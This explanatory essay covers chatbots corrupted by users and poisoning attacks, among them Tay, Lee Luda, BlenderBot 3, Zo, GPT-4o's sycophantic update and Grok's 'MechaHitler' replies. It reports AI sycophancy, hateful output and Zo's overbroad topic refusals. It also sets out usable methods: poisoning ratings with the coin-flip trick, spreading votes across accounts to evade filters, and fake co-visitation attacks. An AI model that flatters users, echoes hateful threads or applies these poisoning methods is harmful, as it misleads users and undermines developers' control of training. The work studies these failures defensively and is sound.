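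When Microsoft said Tay learned, it may have meant only that the bot adapted to each user separately. The line newspapers quoted most came from the Microsoft researcher Kati London, who said Tay got smarter the more you talked to it. Walker (2016), writing in Reason, gives a longer version, in which Tay gets smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". The promise on the web page also mentioned making the experience more personal. If so, a bot could do everything Microsoft advertised without one user affecting what another saw.

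*Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes an exchange in which Tay's reply drew partly on the conversation. On Tay's first day, the article's reporter teased it for failing to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay answered with a tweet about Swift and rape. The reporter's message explains why the reply was about Swift, but it contained nothing resembling the rest of the tweet, which must have come from something Tay already had.

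### Storing what users said

Other offensive tweets that nobody had dictated raise the same puzzle. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that "it was made up". During a dull conversation, somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer and also said that it loved feminism. The Verge, which collected these contradictions, thought that Tay was absorbing some of what people told it.

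Trolls might have caused Tay's contradictory answers about the Holocaust. But a bot that picks its replies from a large collection of tweets by different people would contradict itself in the same way before any troll had spoken to it. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how Tay answered such questions at launch, and nobody seems to have asked it about the Holocaust early enough.

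In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity looked for the sources of Tay's replies. He gives an example of a seemingly witty reply that duplicates a tweet from a month earlier, and writes that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were close to exact repeats of old tweets. He concluded that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet" and may not have learned from its users at all. His essay gives very few examples, so it can't show what share of the offensive replies came from old tweets. It does show that Tay could produce such replies without trolls teaching it, and many people on Twitter were denying the Holocaust in early 2016. If Tay's answer about the Holocaust came from old tweets, nobody deliberately poisoned Tay, and the fault was Microsoft's for collecting bad data and failing to clean it.

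Thomas first wrote that text dictated through "repeat after me" went into Tay's language system, where it could be recombined and reused. He then searched for cases of this, found none, and added a note to the post saying the paragraph was wrong. He read the Gervais reply as an ordinary blunder, in which a program had joined Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism because they often appear together. An anonymous commenter on the post, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, said it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has verified this, but it fits Merity's finding and how XiaoIce worked.

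XiaoIce is also the best reason to think that Tay could have stored what users said. In Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group responsible for XiaoIce, wrote that 26 per cent of the data in its core chat software came from its own conversations with people. By 2018, 70 per cent of its replies came from such conversations. Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company selling an AI scheduling assistant, guessed from XiaoIce that Tay worked the same way. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, he said Tay kept adding new data, including the exact conversations people had with it.

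So Microsoft knew how to build a chatbot that reused its users' words. But XiaoIce had been talking to the public for about 20 months when Wang gave his figure, and neither he nor the 2018 paper says how soon a new conversation became available for replies. Tay could have learned from the dictated messages only if it reused them within four and a half hours. Microsoft's statements about Tay's data suggest a slower process. CNNMoney (2016) reported on launch day that the company would store conversations for up to a year, and that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products".

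Thomas quotes the developer of a small chatbot that did learn from its users and began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He used his logs to trace its hostility to Asians to one particularly vicious person. He left the bot running, and the racism became rarer as the bot picked up more words from other people, although it still came out from time to time months later. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but it includes a log that connects one person's messages to what the bot later said to others, which the Tay story lacks.

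Tay's public tweets could in principle have supplied the same evidence. It would take a distinctive sentence that a user sent to Tay, that appears in no earlier tweet, and that Tay later repeated to someone else who hadn't said it. Many people were looking, and the trolls would have been eager to publicize an example, but none has come to light. Microsoft's deletions make the search harder now, and much of the conversation on Kik and GroupMe was never public. Still, if Tay had been reusing its users' abuse on any scale, somebody would probably have noticed.

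### A coordinated attack, or a badly designed bot

Lee's phrase "coordinated attack" is partly right. People on 4chan and 8chan discussed Tay for hours, mostly before they had a method that worked. Once they had one, they shared it and encouraged each other to use it, but nobody seems to have assigned tasks or decided what Tay should say. Anyone who saw the results on Twitter could join in without visiting either forum. The attack was more opportunistic and less organised than the spam groups' attacks on Gmail's filter.

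Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* partly sides with Microsoft. It complains that many news stories treated Tay as reflecting how people talk online and ignored the group that had set out to corrupt it. But it also cites experienced chatbot designers outside Microsoft who criticised the company, and their case is strong. A feature that posts any sentence a stranger supplies, unchecked and under a company's name, will go wrong as soon as one person, acting alone, thinks of something unpleasant to say.

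BuzzFeed's sources at Microsoft said Tay had filters for vulgarity, and it gave safe stock answers to questions about a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Yet Tay would use the word "Holocaust" and the worst racial slurs. When BuzzFeed asked why the company hadn't blocked them, a spokesperson had no immediate explanation. Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator cited by MIT Technology Review, suggested refusing such words or answering them with a canned reply. A list of forbidden words would have been enough to block slurs that users dictated, but it would have missed "it was made up", which contains nothing offensive out of context, unless it was also applied to the user's question.

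Critics disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Lee implied that Microsoft had tested Tay thoroughly and missed one form of attack. Thomas blamed routine software checks, which he thought should have caught a leftover command before release even if nobody had considered trolls. It seems more likely that the command was a deliberate skill. If so, his explanation fails too, and somebody at Microsoft approved the game without imagining how people would play it.

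XiaoIce's record also supports the critics. When Wang wrote about it in January 2016, it had taken part in more than 10 billion conversations. Some of its users had been rude from the start. A Chinese journalist who interviewed it in July 2014 asked why it didn't get angry when so many people insulted it. XiaoIce reused conversations with those people in its replies, which should have been disastrous if the popular account of Tay was right. But BuzzFeed noted that neither XiaoIce nor a similar Microsoft bot in Japan had suffered anything like Tay's collapse.

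Filtering is one likely reason. Before XiaoIce could reuse a past exchange, its software removed inappropriate content and kept only replies that suited the bot's character. If a user's message contained something improper, XiaoIce could use a reply written by an editor. This description dates from 2018, so Microsoft may have added some of these checks because of Tay. Much of XiaoIce's conversation was also private, so an offensive reply was unlikely to reach a newspaper, whereas Tay posted its replies on Twitter while journalists watched. XiaoIce's record therefore suggests that a chatbot with good filters can survive learning from users, but it can't show that the same filters would have protected Tay.

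### "Repeat after me" as a trigger

MITRE and NIST classify Tay as a case of poisoning, assuming that it learned from its users, but Microsoft has never documented this. The users who tried to teach Tay to like Gamergate were attempting to poison it, since they wanted to change its later answers. Those who dictated slurs got what they wanted at once, whether or not Tay retained anything, so their actions were closer to direct prompt injection.

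Ottenheimer called the command a backdoor, though he said he was using the term "liberally". He meant it in the older computer security sense of an entry point that developers leave open. He compared it to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts the test cards its makers used. Machine-learning researchers worry about a different kind of backdoor, one that an attacker has to plant.

"Repeat after me" resembled a trigger but failed the third condition of the earlier definition, that the pattern should mean nothing to a clean model. It was a fixed phrase that switched on behaviour Tay didn't otherwise show, and it worked whatever sentence came next. But as far as anyone can tell, Tay responded to the phrase from the moment it went online, and the people who exploited it had only discovered it. The phrase was also on a public forum five minutes after its discovery, while a planted trigger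 is useful to its owner because other people don't know it.

Attackers who used the phrase had complete control over Tay's output because they dictated each reply on the spot, whereas in most real backdoors the attacker has to choose the output in advance. They had no such control over the replies they didn't dictate, and nobody could have planned the sentence about Ricky Gervais. Between the abusive replies Tay made ordinary small talk, so in a narrow sense it behaved normally when nobody used the phrase. But Microsoft could see the abuse by reading the account.

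Nobody knows whether anything Tay learned on 23 March would have lasted, because Microsoft took it offline before anyone could test it. Its brief return a week later doesn't settle the question, since nobody has connected its tweets about cannabis with anything the trolls had said. Repeating a user's words leaves nothing behind in the bot. Users' screenshots were still circulating after Microsoft had deleted the tweets.

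## Chatbots corrupted by their users since Tay

After Tay, developers became wary of letting a public chatbot learn directly from strangers. When South Korea's Lee Luda began insulting minorities in January 2021, the head of the company behind it said it was not another Tay, because it did not learn from users' messages straight away. Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and planned to retrain it only in large batches. Users could still provoke either bot within a conversation and influence its next version through the chats and ratings its maker collected.

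Most later scandals came from users provoking the chatbot, or from data and instructions the developers had supplied. The clearest case of users making a model worse was unintentional. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much, and partly blamed ordinary users' ratings.

### Zo and its blocked topics

Microsoft launched Zo, Tay's successor, in December 2016, first on the messaging app Kik and later on Facebook Messenger, Twitter and Skype. Zo avoided subjects that might cause offence. It would not discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the user's remark was friendly, though it would discuss Christianity. In a 2018 Quartz article about these blocks, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme".

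A topic block stops trolls by refusing the topic whatever the user says about it, so it also prevents everyone else from discussing it. It does nothing about subjects that nobody thought to block. In 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter, during a chat about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. When a Business Insider reporter asked about Windows 10 that July, Zo called it spyware. Neither reporter seems to have coached the bot, so both remarks probably came from text that Microsoft had used to build it. Quartz described the block on the Qur'an a year later, and Microsoft may have added it because of the remark to BuzzFeed News. Microsoft retired Zo in stages during 2019.

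### Lee Luda's second-hand sentences

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. More than 750,000 people talked to it within a few weeks. Users abused the bot, and the bot produced abusive messages about minorities. The two problems became a single scandal, although they had different causes.

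Some users set out to have sexual conversations with Luda. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) describes forum posts with screenshots and titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave". Luda had a list of banned words and phrases, but Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, admitted that keyword filtering could not prevent every improper conversation. He also said he had expected users to behave this way. Their behaviour was provocation, and there is no sign that it affected what Luda said to anyone else.

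Users needed much less effort to elicit Luda's remarks about minorities. Bu reports in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* that a user who asked about lesbians got the answers "disgusting" and "creepy". When asked about being disabled, Luda replied that disabled people had no choice but to die. The Korea Herald wrote in its subheading that users had "taught" Luda hate speech, and this version of the story has persisted.

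The investigation by South Korea's privacy regulator points to a different source for Luda's insults. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. The messages came from 600,000 users of the company's earlier apps, one of which analysed couples' messages to judge their affection for each other. Scatter Lab also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Luda chose its replies. An insult from Luda was therefore something a real person had typed in a private chat. Users also reported that Luda had given out real names and home addresses, which fits this explanation.

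With this design, a user's question affected which stored message came up, but it could add a new one only if the company put users' chats into the database. Kim said that Scatter Lab would first mark what was acceptable and what was not, and that it hoped to use hostile conversations as training material within a few months. The company said that Luda's prejudices came from the original data, not from its first users. Scatter Lab was admitting its own fault, which makes this account more credible, since companies in trouble often blame the public.

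Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on 11 January. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes the company's promise to fix its weaknesses. Four days later, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company decided to destroy the database and the trained model once the official investigations were over. The regulator fined it 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for misusing personal data. Luda later returned with new training, Asia Economy reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

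### BlenderBot 3's first weekend

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, as a research demonstration that would collect conversations for later training. The bot could search the web and keep long-term notes about the person it was talking to. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. The paper calls its plan "continual learning", but a footnote explains that training would happen in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

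The bot was making offensive remarks within days. Fortune (2022) noted that Meta had warned of this from the start. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the responses "painful" to see and reported that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 bot messages, or about 290, as inappropriate. Meta had not yet retrained the model, so nobody could have taught it these replies. They must have come from its original training text, web pages it found, or what the user had just said.

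Users' flags understated how often the bot wrote inappropriate messages. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues report that paid workers reviewed a sample of messages from the first three months and judged 1.1 per cent of the bot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged. The researchers classed a conversation as hostile if an automatic filter marked more than 5 per cent of its messages as inappropriate, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. They estimated that about 30 per cent of participants were hostile. Provocation made inappropriate replies about four times as likely, raising their share from 0.6 per cent in ordinary conversations to 2.4 per cent in hostile ones.

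### Learning from a crowd that includes trolls

Xu and colleagues then ran an approximate test of the popular story about Tay by training a small version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate everything that users had typed. They measured the result with a reward model, a second program trained to predict whether a person would rate a reply as good. The share of good replies fell from 82.9 to 79.0 per cent, a modest drop given how many of the users were hostile.

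Ratings were more useful. BlenderBot 3 had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a troll could click the wrong one on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated the users, so they knew which ones were trolls. They trained a program to tell safe messages from offensive ones, using about ten labelled messages from each user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, so about 40 per cent of all the labels were wrong.

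The filter that did best against these trolls works like this:

1. Divide the data into several parts. Train a model on all the parts except one, use it to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat until every message has a prediction.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and discard everything from users who disagree too often.
3. Among the remaining users, discard the single messages where label and prediction disagree.
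4. Train the final model on what is left.

The filter relies on trolls' tendency to repeat themselves. If the limit is 50 per cent and a user's labels disagree with the model's predictions on seven messages out of ten, the filter discards all ten, including any false labels that matched the predictions. If only one label disagrees, it discards only that message.

With helpers alone, the final model made errors 4 per cent of the time. Trolls raised the error rate to 31 per cent when there was no filter. Discarding single messages lowered it to 19 per cent, discarding whole users to 23, and doing both to 12. A perfect filter, which identified every troll, would have reached 8 per cent. Each run used only 200 training messages, so the ranking of the methods matters more than the exact figures. Ju and colleagues also tried a related method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and again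 got better results when they considered the user as well as the message.

The filter failed against what Ju and colleagues call a gaslight troll, who sends only subtle abuse and always labels it safe. The error rate was 21 per cent without a filter and 28 per cent with the combined one. Discarding whole users raised it to 38 per cent, even though everything this method removed came from trolls. The researchers suggest that the filtering failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse for a model to learn from. They consider this kind of troll realistic. A patient group with a plan would behave much more like gaslight trolls than like people who click the wrong button for fun, so the defence would be weakest against a coordinated campaign.

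When Meta retrained BlenderBot 3, filtering out suspicious users helped only a little. A reward model trained on users' clicks agreed with paid judges 80.7 per cent of the time, and removing unreliable users raised the figure to 82.0. Training it instead on about 23,000 ratings from paid workers gave 88.8 per cent, and adding the filtered clicks raised that to 89.2. Much of the feedback seemed honest even in hostile conversations, so there was less to filter than one might expect. People judged 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original.

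Meta also used the hostile conversations as training data, much as Scatter Lab had intended to. The researchers trained small versions of the model to change the subject when a conversation turned nasty. At first they used a single stock sentence, and the share of good replies fell from 90.4 to 39.7 per cent. They had expected the model to overuse the sentence in harmless conversations, which is roughly what people disliked about Zo. Varying the sentence and adding examples of when not to use it brought the share back to 90.4 per cent. In the most hostile test conversations, 99.6 per cent of this version's replies were safe, compared with 64.2 per cent for the original small model.

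### From a thumbs-up to new weights

A click on a thumbs-up button does nothing to the conversation in which the user makes it. It can change the model for everybody later on, through a series of steps that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in outline:

1. The company stores the question, the answer and the click.
2. It turns many clicks into a reward signal, a number that says how much users would like a given answer. A common way to do this is to train a reward model, as Meta did.
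3. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, and each answer gets a score from the reward signal.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that answers with high scores become more likely and answers with low scores less likely.
5. The company tests the new weights and releases them to all its users.

Companies combine several reward signals, for correctness, safety, helpfulness and so on. In the simplest case there are two, and the total reward for an answer is

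R = a·P + b·U

where P is the company's main signal, U is predicted approval by users, and a and b are the importance given to each, adding up to 1. Suppose somebody shows the chatbot a bad business plan. A frank answer scores P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one scores P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. If user approval counts for 20 per cent, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more likely. The balance tips at about 43 per cent. No user has to change his behaviour for this to happen.

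OpenAI believes that user feedback helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

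OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change may have contributed. It published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the clicks, so how much they contributed is uncertain. But the explanation was embarrassing enough that OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company looked at their clicks, preferences and usage. They liked it, as could be expected of a model trained to please users like them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

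OpenAI added emergency instructions to the model late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when its metrics look good.

Nobody was trying to change the model, so this was not poisoning as defined earlier. Meta's filter, which flags users who disagree with everyone else, would not have prevented it, because the problem came from a preference that a great many users shared.

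### Rating falsehoods on purpose

An attacker who wants to exploit ratings can only rate what the model writes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way round this in *LLM Hypnosis*. They invented an animal called a wag and asked a model to flip a coin. They told it to reply that the wag lives in the African jungle and likes apples if the coin came up heads, and that no such species is recognised if it came up tails. They then gave a thumbs-up to the false answer and a thumbs-down to the true one.

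The coin matters because of how training works. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. In a simplified model with only two possible answers, the average effect of each attempt is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

The factor p is included because the attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, and the factor 1 − p because an answer that is already almost certain cannot become much more likely. Their product is about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so each attempt is about 25 times as effective at p = 0.5 as at either of the other values.

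Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before training and 51 per cent afterwards. The figure was 65 per cent when the attacker had added "What is a wag?" to the end of his coin-flip prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

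The results were much weaker when the researchers simply asked what a wag was. With 2,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answer. With 10,000 ratings, half of them the attacker's, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The attack worked better on code, where the attacker rewarded programs that skip a routine security check when they connect to a website. The trained model left out the check in 60 per cent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. The flattery in GPT-4o fits that pattern.

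They also argue that the number of false ratings matters more than their share of the total. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time before any attack and 73 per cent of the time with 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones. If this held for much larger collections, size would protect a chatbot far less than it protects a big mail service's word counts. But 10,000 ratings is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the multiple-choice format makes the attack look more effective than it is. The claim that the attack works equally well with other training methods is also doubtful. Under a second method, DPO, the corresponding figures were only 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for open questions.

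The experiment put the ratings directly into the training set, so it doesn't show that a company would accept them. When the researchers tried the coin trick on GPT-5, it gave the planted answer 43 per cent of the time, but nobody retrained it on the results. A filter like Meta's might well flag one account that kept approving odd answers to coin-flip questions. An attacker would do better to spread the votes over many accounts, as the spammers did.

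### Grok and the posts above it

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when people mention its account. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the Daily Dot, the episode began with posts from an account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which was probably fake. People then asked Grok to say more, and its answers got worse.

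xAI published an unusually specific explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, and named three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct. Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

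Grok reads the earlier posts in a thread before it replies. xAI said that some of its instructions, while they were in force, made Grok put agreement with those posts ahead of its other rules, so it answered hateful threads with hateful replies. Anyone who posted in a thread could therefore affect Grok's reply to someone else, which a user dictating to Tay could not do. But the effect depended on the thread, and Grok's weights did not change.

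This account is incomplete. The Daily Dot mentions strange replies from as early as 5 July, two days before the faulty update. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives a likely reason: over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted. Musk's explanation on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" therefore covers only part of the problem.

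xAI switched off Grok's replies, removed the old instructions, reorganised the code around them and began publishing the current ones. This did not quite end the matter. In a blog post of 15 July, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a further statement from xAI about Grok 4, its newest model. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the web, where it found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and used the name. The company responded with another instruction, that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from what earlier versions had said.

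Screenshots of Tay's tweets also remained available after the tweets were deleted, but Tay could not look them up. Grok's bad behaviour on one day became source material for its answers a week later, although nobody had planned it. Someone could do the same thing deliberately by provoking a chatbot, publicising the result and waiting for a later model to find it.

### Was there another Tay?

No group of users is known to have deliberately done lasting damage to any of these chatbots, as people say happened to Tay. Most of the offensive replies from Luda and Grok came from material or instructions that their developers had supplied. BlenderBot 3 improved even though many of the users it learned from were trolls. GPT-4o is the only one whose weights users seem to have made worse, and those users were not organised.

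No attacker planted a trigger in any of these chatbots. An abusive thread worked a little like a trigger on Grok, since it switched on behaviour that was otherwise less common. But the weakness came from Grok's old instructions, any sufficiently nasty thread would set it off, and the effect should have gone once xAI removed those instructions. Users also had limited control over the output. Luda's users could only bring up messages already in its database, and no one chose to make GPT-4o flatter people.

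Like a backdoor, GPT-4o's update passed the developer's tests. But its flattery was visible in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. This made the update easy to undo, because OpenAI still had the previous weights and restoring them removed whatever the model had learned from the clicks. If a company discovered false ratings a year later, after several more rounds of training, restoring the old weights would also discard a year of improvements.

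The attack that Hillel and colleagues tested is closer to the popular story of Tay than any of the real incidents. It changes the weights, the attacker chooses the falsehood, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Because it has no trigger, it is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. They mention earlier research that did plant triggers through ratings data, but the attackers in such studies could usually rate the model's answers and also write them, which a member of the public cannot do.

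A real campaign of this kind would be hard to recognise from outside. People would see only that a new version of the chatbot expressed different opinions or behaved differently, which might equally result from new data, new instructions or a change in what users like. Only the company could trace the difference to a group of accounts, and only if it had kept its rating records and thought to check them.

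## Fake users and fake clicks in recommender systems

A recommender picks what a website or app shows someone next, such as another video or a row of similar products. It learns from what users watch, click and buy, and people have faked those actions, much as spammers sent Gmail false "not spam" reports.

Fake activity can inflate a total, such as a song's play count, which matters where a site ranks items by popularity or pays per play. It can also change which items the system has learned to associate with each other, and these associations help decide who else sees an item. Inflated totals are well documented in real campaigns, but the evidence of changed associations in recommenders comes mostly from experiments and one prank on Amazon in 2002.

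### From shared visitors to a recommendation

Many sites show a list under each item with a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed". To fill it, the site counts the visits to each item and how often people visit two items in the same session. Joint visits alone would be misleading, because a bestseller shares some visitors with almost everything. The site therefore divides them by a number that grows with the popularity of both items. One common formula is

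similarity = joint visits / √(visits to A × visits to B)

Suppose a popular video has 10,000 visits, an attacker's video has 100, and 5 visits are common to both. Their similarity is 5/√(10,000 × 100), or 0.005. The attacker then runs a script that opens both videos, one after the other, 500 times. There are now 505 joint visits, 10,500 visits to the popular video and 600 to the attacker's, so the similarity rises to 505/√(10,500 × 600), or about 0.20. In the site's records, 84 per cent of the visits to the attacker's video now come from people who also watched the popular one.

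The attack succeeds if the attacker's video, with a similarity of 0.20, ranks above a video already on the popular video's list. Suppose the last video on the list has 2,000 visits, 600 of them shared with the popular video. The fake visits raised the popular video's total, which lowered this video's similarity from 0.134 to 0.131. The attacker's video therefore replaces it, and 244 fake visits would have been enough.

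*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) attributes the square-root formula to Amazon and describes a YouTube version that divides by the plain product of the two totals. Dividing by the product favours little-watched videos more strongly, and in the same example the attacker would need only 36 fake visits. YouTube excluded videos below a minimum number of views, which blocks some of these attacks. But every fake joint visit also counts as a view, so the attack helps the video reach that minimum.

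These lists also affect personal recommendations. YouTube's system, as Yang and colleagues describe it, combined the lists for all the videos a person had watched and chose recommendations from them. It could therefore recommend the attacker's video today to someone who had watched the popular video last week, even while they were watching something else.

Other recommenders learn from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the user has bought or watched the item. They predict which of the blanks would interest each user. The attacker adds rows for fake users, an attack that researchers were still refining in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026). *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) classes both fake users and fake joint visits as poisoning. It treats "profile pollution" separately because that attack corrupts one person's history,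 not the shared data.

### Promotion and demotion attacks

An attacker may try to make the system recommend an item to as many people as possible (a promotion attack) or recommend an item, perhaps a competitor's, to as few as possible (a demotion attack).

Demoting an item takes more work than promoting one, because an attacker can't delete real visits and has to raise other items above it instead. To push a rival's product from third place off a list of five, he must create separate fake visits for the products in fourth, fifth and sixth place until all three rank above it.

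To promote an item, an attacker has to choose which other items, called anchors by Yang and colleagues, it should appear beside. A popular anchor has more visitors but usually takes more fake visits, since the other items on its recommendation list tend to be popular too. With 300 fake visits, an attacker might get a video beside one that has 10,000 views or, at 30 visits each, beside ten that have 1,500 views each, which would reach more people. Yang and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem and solved for the set of anchors with the most traffic that the attacker has enough fake visits to target. On an artificial site with 100,000 items, this method gave the target much more exposure than starting with the most popular items and working down.

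In the same simulation, an attacker who could see only the public recommendation lists and had to estimate everything else still got almost a third of the exposure available to an insider with the site's full records.

### Experiments on working websites

Yang and colleagues then tried the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating the numbers they couldn't see and three weeks attacking from a single server. To look like many visitors, they varied the timing of the visits and sent them through a commercial service with more than 100 servers around the world, which cost about $10 a month.

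YouTube was the easiest to study because it shows each video's view count. The researchers made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours and played each video for around three minutes to make YouTube more likely to count the visit. They used anchors with 500 to 10,000 views. More than half of the attacks on individual anchors worked, for both promotion and demotion. On average, each promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 others, which together had over 600,000 views.

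The attack was less successful on eBay, which hid view counts and gave registered users much more weight. The researchers had to set up ten fake accounts there. On Yelp, they got a typical target onto the lists of more than 20 restaurants, although some positions on those lists never changed, perhaps because sponsors had paid for them. On LinkedIn, a target appeared on about 15 more lists than before. Amazon was harder to measure because, once an item had sold about five times, the site replaced its view-based list with a purchase-based one. The researchers excluded such items, so the Amazon figures cover only the lists that stayed open to attack.

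These are experiments, and the researchers reported the weakness to the companies. They are still better evidence than most work on poisoning, because attackers with no inside access changed recommendations that real visitors saw. The reported success rates are probably somewhat too high. Items move on and off these lists without an attack, and only a comparison with untouched items would show how much of the change the attack caused, especially in the demotion tests. The view counts also measure past visitors to the anchors, and many people who watch a video never look at the list beside it.

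Yang and colleagues suggest asking visitors who make many requests in a short time to prove they are human, which none of the five sites did. They also suggest showing view counts only as a range. In their simulation, rounding the counts into bands of 2,000 cut the attacker's gain by about 40 per cent.

### The prank on Amazon's related-items list

In 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a new book by the conservative American broadcaster Pat Robertson, listed other items that customers shopping for the book had also shopped for. The list included a sex manual for gay men. Amazon quickly deleted the list, according to *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out*, a Christianity Today news round-up.

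Amazon investigated and said the results were "not that of hundreds of customers going to the same items". This is good evidence of tampering, because the company had the logs, but it doesn't show the method. The statement would fit either a few people clicking back and forth between the two pages or a break-in. Christianity Today calls the culprits hackers and says they had moved on to another set of recommendations on the page by the following week.

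Repeated clicking would have been enough, because a new book's page has few real visits. If the two pages had 200 and 300 visits in all, 50 joint visits would give them a similarity of 0.20 under the formula above. The script reached the same similarity with a popular video using 500 joint visits.

If the pranksters did it this way, they changed an association without needing to make either book look popular. Their choice of book also shows why an operator can't always recognise poisoning from the result. According to Christianity Today, Amazon's own suggestion on Robertson's page at the time was that customers who wore clothes also shopped for clean underwear and cheetah-print slippers.

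### Fabricated trends on Turkish Twitter

Twitter's list of trending topics, which the site refreshed every five minutes, showed what people were suddenly posting about. Companies in Turkey sold places on it. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019, revised 2021), worked out how they did it. ("Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support.)

1. The seller controls thousands of accounts. Some are fake, and others belong to real people who have handed over their passwords, for instance to a scheme that promises free followers.
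2. Within a few minutes, many of these accounts each post one tweet containing the customer's slogan and some filler. The filler was random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", probably to get past spam filters.
3. The accounts delete the tweets, usually within ten minutes.
4. The slogan appears on the trends list, where real users notice it and start to discuss it.

Deleting the tweets hid the attack from the public and from the owners of the hijacked accounts. It also cleared the gibberish from the new trend's page, which the customer could then fill. The attack worked because Twitter counted tweets without checking whether they still existed. In 71 per cent of the cases for which the researchers had exact times, the attackers had deleted every tweet before the slogan reached the trends list.

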